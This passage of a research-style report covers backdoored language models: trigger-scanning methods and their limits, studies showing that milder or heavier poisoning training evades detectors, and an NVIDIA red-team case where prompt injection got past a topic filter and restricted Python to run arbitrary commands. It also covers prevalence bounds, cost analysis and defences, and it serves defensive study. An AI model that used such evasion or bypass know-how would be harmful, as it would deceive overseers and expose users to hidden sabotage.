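The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 settings for how it picks words. A backdoored model often reproduces some of its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then searches these outputs for recurring strings, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This step makes the method practical, because searching all possible strings would take far too long with a modern model's vocabulary.

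Next, the scanner places each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The first term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for real triggers, because the model handles them almost separately from the other text. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it drops when a trigger forces a particular response. The last term is low when the model's normal answer has become unlikely. The Greek letters are the weights on the terms. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

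A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, although other models were less sensitive to parts of the trigger.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor produces a fixed phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor produces insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
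| Clean | 13 | 0 |

These are good results, especially since two earlier detectors did worse on the same models. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tested BAIT, one of the two earlier detectors, on models that write code, and BAIT flagged every clean one. Adding an analysis of security flaws to BAIT eliminated the false alarms, but the combination found only 30% of the compromised models.

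The Microsoft tests covered only models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters that had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. If a few hundred poisoned documents were mixed with billions of others in pretraining, a model may not have memorised them well enough to repeat them. The scanner's last step is also less general than the rest of the method, because it checks only for a fixed response or insecure code, and someone would have to write a new check for other behaviours. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-matches of the trigger. Matsuoka concludes that the scanner is useful as one layer of protection but can't certify a large leading model as clean.

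Broad triggers are a problem for other methods too. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied backdoors triggered by a situation, such as a particular year. They already knew what the backdoor did and tried to work out the trigger from the model's internal activity. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other scanners inspect the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. The weights of eight models trained to evade the method still contained signs of the trigger, but the scanner's overall ranking no longer put the trigger first. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on small models and was much less effective on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor became statistically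 insignificant. Their programme ended without solving backdoor detection in large language models.

An attacker may not need a special method to evade detection. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted backdoors in a small text classifier and varied only how intensely it trained on the poisoned data. Their usual version poisoned 3% of the data and stopped training once the attack success rate reached 70%. A gentler version poisoned 0.5% and made smaller adjustments to the weights. A more aggressive version made larger adjustments and continued for 200 passes through the data.

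Three detectors were tested on models with three kinds of trigger on two datasets, which gave 18 comparisons. Both the gentler and the more aggressive training made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18. In one case, a detector's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. On a standard benchmark, the same three detectors had found between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models.

The detectors failed for different reasons. Two of them search for a trigger by following the slope of the model's error downward. Aggressive training confined the low error to a narrow region and left the error around it flat, so the search was likely to miss it. Gentle training left a broad but shallow dip, so the search could reach the right place without finding anything remarkable. The third detector compares statistics of the weights with those of known backdoored models, and aggressive training pushed the weights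 outside the range that the detector had learned.

Yan and colleagues tested one small model, and the Microsoft scanner doesn't follow gradients in this way, so their result doesn't directly apply to it. But the result does expose a gap in the Microsoft tests, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained all 45 of their own backdoored models until training stopped improving them. A model trained just long enough for the backdoor to work might memorize less of the poisoned data, which the scanner looks for first.

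### What a clean scan of 1,000 models would show

Suppose that somebody scans 1,000 randomly chosen models and finds no backdoors. Let p be the prevalence, expressed as a share of all models, and s the scanner's sensitivity, meaning the share of backdoored models that it catches. Each model then has a chance of s × p of being both backdoored and caught, so the chance of finding nothing in n models is (1 − s × p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 5%:

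p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With any higher prevalence, the chance of at least one detection would have been above 95%. The table applies the bound to 800,000 models, roughly the number on Hugging Face at the time of the *CLIBE* scan.

| Share of backdoors the scanner catches | Upper bound on prevalence | Backdoored models possible among 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | about 2,400 |
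| 50% | 0.6% | about 4,800 |
| 5% | 6% | about 48,000 |

If the scanner catches a twentieth of backdoors instead of half, the same clean result is compatible with ten times as many of them. The estimate therefore depends on the scanner's sensitivity to backdoors that real attackers plant, which nobody can measure without a collection of real cases. The 88% from the Microsoft tests applies to fixed phrases planted by researchers. If only a tenth of real backdoors were of that kind and the scanner missed all the others, its sensitivity to real backdoors would be about 9%, and the upper bound would rise to 3.4%.

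False alarms complicate the calculation. Suppose one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and the scanner catches half of backdoored models but also flags 2% of clean ones. A scan of 1,000 models would flag about 20 clean models and have an even chance of flagging the backdoored one. Investigators would then have to examine every flagged model, and their findings can be inconclusive, as they were for the toxicity classifier. If they wrongly clear a backdoored model, the sensitivity of the whole procedure falls and the upper bound rises.

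The formula also assumes that the models are independent, but many uploaded models are modified versions of a few popular ones. Testing a thousand models derived from ten originals can reveal little more about backdoors in the originals than testing the ten would. A random sample also gives an unused model the same weight as one with 190,000 downloads a month.

The backdoor rate among models on Hugging Face is very weak evidence about the few frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading developers. Frontier models are not a random sample of those uploads. Their developers have stronger security than a hobbyist and train on different data, and the models attract attackers who wouldn't bother with an obscure upload. The bound for uploaded models could therefore be too high or too low for frontier models. Scanning frontier models directly requires access to their weights, and for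 most of them only the developer has that access.

Even with that access, there are too few models to estimate a useful rate. If a scanner that catches half of backdoors found none in ten frontier models, the same formula would give an upper bound of 52%. It makes more sense to estimate the risk for each model separately. Someone who thought a particular model had a 2% chance of containing a backdoor should lower that estimate to about 1% after a clean result from this scanner. They would have to base the initial 2% on what they know about the developer's data, staff and security, because they can't get it from scanning a thousand other models.

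## How should security priorities be set when prevalence is unknown?

Security teams have to spend their budgets before anyone knows how many models contain backdoors. Some specialists would prioritize the attacks people have already seen, above all prompt injection. Others want protection against backdoors now, because they think waiting for a confirmed case could lead to serious losses.

### The case for putting observed attacks first

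Attackers tend to take the easiest route that works. Someone who wants a company's agent to run a command could poison web pages, wait months for a developer to train on them, and hope that the backdoor survives post-training. Or they could put instructions on a page that the agent will read the same day. If the instructions fail, the attacker can reword them and try again.

According to Günnemann and colleagues' summary of talks at the November 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, Giovanni Cherubin called prompt injection the main threat and argued that every approach to stopping it so far has inherent limitations. Ilia Shumailov took a similar view, saying that few effective defences are ready for use despite a great deal of research. But the seminar produced no ranking of prompt injection against backdoors.

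Experience with deployed systems points the same way. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024) lists problems that the red team at the chip company NVIDIA (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses) had seen in practice. They include plug-ins that let attackers run code, indirect prompt injections and wrong permissions on confidential documents, but no backdoors. In one case, an application wrote and ran small programs to analyse data. It had a filter for off-topic questions and allowed only a restricted form of Python, but a team member's prompt injection got past both and could run any command on the machine. This is good evidence that prompt injection works. The absence of backdoors from the list is weaker evidence that they are rare, because testing an application would rarely reveal a hidden response to an unknown trigger.

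Real cases of poisoning also fit the idea that attackers look for easy routes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over training. They describe three exceptions. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-checking service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, which made poisoning easy. A developer who let a language model learn continuously from its users would make poisoning more attractive to attackers.

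People who worry about backdoors reply that observed attacks are a biased sample, because victims are reluctant to report attacks and attackers have no reason to publicize them, as Banerjee notes in an essay on tampering with AI systems. The easiest attack also depends on the target. A model on a closed military network may never read anything an outsider can write, which rules out most prompt injections, but a backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger could still work there.

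A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar described two ways of assessing risk that help explain this disagreement. A weakest-link assessment identifies the easiest attack, which an attacker will probably try. A full attack-surface assessment adds up the risk from every feasible attack. Prompt injection may well be the weakest link in most applications, but a defender who fixes only the weakest link can still face considerable risk from other attacks.

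### The case for acting early on backdoors

A company can't rely on ordinary tests to find a backdoor before it adopts a model. When Hu and colleagues gave their largest models a set of standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned ones scored 58.5% on average and the clean one 58.3%. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may not be able to audit a model's weights as they often can open-source software.

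Removing a backdoor can also be expensive. If the developer knows the trigger, they can block it in the model's inputs or train the model to ignore it. If they know only that someone tampered with the data, they can't easily check whether a repair has worked, and they might have to go back to an earlier copy of the model or repeat the pretraining. Vassilev and colleagues list several ways to repair a backdoored model, including further training and removing parts of the network. But most of the defences they review were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern.

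In the meantime, everyone who uses the model is exposed, because a backdoor is present in every copy of it and in many of the models that other companies build from it. A prompt injection affects only systems that read the attacker's text, although Vassilev and colleagues note that an email assistant that reads an injection could forward it to everyone in the user's contact list.

Some protection also has to be in place before training starts. A developer that doesn't record where its data came from may be unable to find out after an attack. Miyazono, in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, observes that businesses and some government departments adopt AI on the assumption that later improvements will fix its known problems, and warns that these improvements "may not come in time to prevent catastrophes".

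Opponents can reply that the same argument would justify spending on many threats that nobody has seen. Without real attacks to study, researchers may also build the wrong defences. Another Dagstuhl working group complained that many proposed attacks and defences soon lose relevance because researchers fit them too closely to artificial tests.

The argument for acting early also applies to prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but few websites had protected themselves by the time attacks peaked around 2010. Safer designs became normal only after a decade of breaches. Prompt injection already works, and David C fears that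 companies will again wait for breaches before adopting safer designs.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a measure costs C and reduces the chance of a loss L by a fraction r. If the chance of the loss without the measure is p, the measure saves p × r × L on average. It pays for itself when

p > C / (r × L)

A measure that costs $1 million and halves the chance of a $1 billion loss is worth buying if the loss would otherwise have a probability above 0.2%, or 1 in 500. These figures are invented, but the example shows that a security team doesn't need a precise estimate. A team that puts the probability anywhere between 0.5% and 5% should buy the measure, even though the top of that range is ten times the bottom, while a team that puts it between 0.001% and 0.1% shouldn't.

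In the formula, p is the probability that a model contains a backdoor and that the backdoor leads to the loss, not the prevalence of backdoors. If 1% of models contained a backdoor and a tenth of those backdoors led to the loss, p would be 0.1%, and the measure would not be worth its cost.

A team with a limited budget also has to compare the measure with other ways to spend the money. Suppose two measures cost $1 million each. Scanning models for backdoors halves the chance of the $1 billion backdoor loss. Limiting what agents can do reduces that chance by a fifth and also saves $5 million in losses from prompt injection.

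| Chance of the backdoor loss | Average saving from scanning | Average saving from limiting agents | Better first purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 million | $5.2 million | Limits |
| 0.2% | $1 million | $5.4 million | Limits |
| 1% | $5 million | $7 million | Limits |
| 2% | $10 million | $9 million | Scanning |
| 10% | $50 million | $25 million | Scanning |

Scanning becomes the better first purchase when the probability of a backdoor is above about 1.7%, but it can still be worth buying second at lower probabilities. Once the team has limited its agents, four-fifths of the backdoor risk remains. Scanning would halve that, which justifies its cost if the original probability was above 0.25%. Between 0.25% and 1.7%, the team should therefore buy both and start with the limits. If the budget is large enough, people who disagree about whether backdoors deserve priority may still agree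 on what to buy.

Real proposals can cost far more than $1 million. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono's policy brief for IFP, proposes a $250 million pilot in which red teams would test how leading AI laboratories curate data and post-train models. If the pilot halved the chance of a $1 billion loss, it would be worth its cost only if the probability of that loss without it were above 50%. For a $100 billion loss, the threshold would be 0.5%. The case for the pilot therefore depends on very large harms or on what the government would learn from it, which the formula leaves out.

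### Where the calculation fails

Nobody has a confirmed case from which to estimate the loss. The threshold for the $1 million measure would be 2% if the loss were $100 million and 0.02% if it were $10 billion. The claim that a measure halves the risk is just as hard to check. A team could choose figures within these ranges to justify almost any decision, so it should calculate the threshold for several sizes of loss.

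Attackers also adapt to defences. Willison (2025), a software developer, objects to the common argument that a defence against prompt injection is worthwhile if it works 99% of the time. He thinks it's reasonable to expect a defence that works every time, as the standard protection against SQL injection does when developers apply it correctly. Much of the problem is that attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, halving that chance only reduces the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts from 99.4% to 92%. Someone who poisons pretraining data gets fewer attempts, because developers don't start a new model every day, but can still design the poison to avoid a known defence. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack the designers hadn't foreseen.

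Better defenses against one kind of attack can make another more likely. If companies became much better at stopping prompt injections, some attackers would presumably turn to backdoors, and the probability in the formula would rise. The ranking in the table would then need recalculating.

The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss. Suppose a backdoor would cause $1 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $50 million and customers and the public the rest. The $1 million measure would be worth its cost to society if the probability of this damage were above 0.2%, but to the developer only if it were above 4%. At 1%, a developer that considered only its own finances would not buy the measure, even though it would save society $5 million on average. Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives alone probably won't produce the research and engineering this problem requires.

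### Which measures are worth having anyway?

A security team can avoid much of this uncertainty by starting with measures that would be useful even if nobody ever planted a backdoor.

| Measure | Attackers it mainly hinders | Benefit without backdoors | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance and filtering | Outsiders who publish on the web | Cleaner data and a record of its sources | Hash checks stop one known attack completely, but filters rarely distinguish poisoned text from clean text |
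| Vetting of data suppliers and staff | Contractors and employees | Less theft and careless work | No direct measurements for backdoors |
| Signed model files | Intruders who replace a finished model | Detects altered or corrupted files | Reliable against later changes, useless against earlier poisoning |
| Limits on what an agent may execute | Anyone whose backdoor makes an agent act | Contains prompt injections and ordinary mistakes | Strong for actions the limits block, none for bad advice |
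| Scanning | Mainly publishers of modified open models | Little, unless it also looks for malware | Good results on simple backdoors in small models |
| Incident reporting | Nobody directly | Warnings about every kind of attack | Revealed the poisoning of VirusTotal |

Limiting what an agent may execute is the strongest candidate for top priority, because it protects against dangerous commands whether they come from a backdoor, a prompt injection or a mistake. Harang reports that the short-term remedy after the attack on the data-analysis application was to block the release. For the longer term, he recommends running such programs in a sandbox, an isolated, short-lived environment with no external network access. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned had to download a program from the attacker's server, so they would have done no harm in such a sandbox.

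Cutting an agent off from the network can also block legitimate work. The backdoor in that experiment worked best when users asked the agent to set up software, which often requires downloads. A company that wants an agent for such work would need to allow some network access, but only to approved sources.

Limits designed only for prompt injection could also fail to contain a backdoor. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent that reads an email from a stranger loses access to sensitive tools. But a naturally occurring trigger, such as a file path, can arrive in a request from a trusted employee, and the agent would then keep all the employee's privileges. To contain such a backdoor, a company has to restrict what the agent can do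 even for trusted users.

Limiting what an agent can execute doesn't help much when the harm is in the output the user asked for. An agent that writes software must be allowed to write code, and a backdoor could make that code insecure. The company then needs to check the code with separate tools or people, which it should do anyway because models without backdoors also write insecure code.

Developers can filter out poisoned data before training, but Vassilev and colleagues say that filtering works better when the attacker controls a large share of the dataset, so it is a weak defence against a few hundred documents. Provenance records can still help after an attack. If a developer traces a backdoor to one website or contractor, it can check which other models used the same source.

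Signatures and vetting protect against people whom filters don't stop. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed a file since it was signed, but a publisher can sign a model that already contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work on undetectable backdoors and conclude that preventing insider threats throughout the supply chain would become more important if such backdoors proved practical. Vetting helps with this but can't guarantee that nobody accepts a bribe later, so a developer would also want to prevent any one employee from changing the training data or weights alone.

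Scanning is the measure whose value depends most on how common backdoors are. Microsoft recommends its own scanner only as one part of a broader defence. For a company that downloads many open models, an automatic scan may still take little enough effort to be worthwhile even if backdoors are rare.

Incident reporting is the only measure in the table that could show how often attackers try, though it doesn't stop attacks by itself. Researchers know about the VirusTotal case because MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reported it. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Kathrin Grosse of IBM Research suggested incident reporting as a possible way to answer open questions about AI security in companies and among ordinary users. Reports would have to include suspected cases and investigations that found nothing, since confirmed backdoors may be too rare or too well hidden to support an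 estimate.

### What official guidance recommends

The NIST taxonomy covers most of these measures. It recommends that publishers of web-scale datasets provide hashes and that users check their downloads against them. It also says that ordinary security scans of model files can manage some risks, that finding poisoned text in a large dataset may be very difficult, and that developers can reduce risk by treating models as untrusted components. But the guidance is voluntary and doesn't rank these measures. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open how an organisation should decide whether to develop or use an AI system given these attacks. They also don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because they think it depends too much on the application.

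David C gives firmer advice for the UK, though only on prompt injection. He thinks developers may never eliminate it, because a language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from other text. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may not be a good use for a language model. Otherwise, he advises designers to assume that an attacker could do the worst that the model's tools allow, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software rules instead of relying on the model's judgement.

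He links his advice to TS 104 223, a standard for basic AI security from the European standards organisation ETSI. He also recommends training developers, marking outside text so that the model is less likely to obey it, and keeping detailed logs. He expects attackers to need several attempts, and their failed tool calls could give the defender an early warning. This would work less well for backdoors, because a backdoor that doesn't activate leaves nothing unusual in the log, and an attacker who published the model could have practised on their own copy.

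Large technology companies give similar advice. Microsoft recommends several layers of defence, including a secure process for building and deploying models, testing, monitoring and governance. Harang, a specialist at NVIDIA, advises designers to treat everything a model writes as if an attacker could have written it. NIST, the NCSC and Harang address different threats, but all conclude that a system should remain safe when its model misbehaves. An organisation can follow this advice without estimating how common backdoors are.

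### Developers, companies and governments

A frontier developer should put more effort into preventing backdoors than its customers do, because only the developer can check the training data, vet the people who supply it and control who changes the weights. If it keeps the weights secret, only it can scan them. A backdoor it misses can reach every customer. The developer still has to protect its own agents from prompt injection, but customers can help by limiting the tools they connect.

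A company that uses open models has almost no influence over how others trained them. It can choose a publisher that would suffer if a backdoor were found, check that the downloaded file is the one the publisher released, and use a file format that can't run hidden code. For most such companies, the next priority should be to limit what their agents can do, since this protects them from attacks that already happen. Scanning models for backdoors should come after that, unless the company uses many models from unknown publishers or will use a model for an especially dangerous task.

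Governments have more reason than most companies to worry about backdoors, because a foreign state might spend years and a lot of money trying to influence them. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* considers hidden objectives particularly serious in government, where frontier models influence what policymakers read, draft and decide. Restricting an agent's tools doesn't prevent it from slanting a briefing. Banerjee argues that a slant that appears in every context is relatively easy to detect, but officials might never notice one that appears only when they ask about a particular country. For important decisions, officials could compare answers from models by different developers, though this fails if all the models learned from the same poisoned source.

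A government can also fund protection that no single company has enough reason to fund. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government start research programmes on detecting tampered models, on securing AI infrastructure and on AI control. AI control means monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful behaviour, without relying on proof that the model is clean. Control research would be useful even if backdoors turned out to be very rare, because models can also misbehave without being tampered with.
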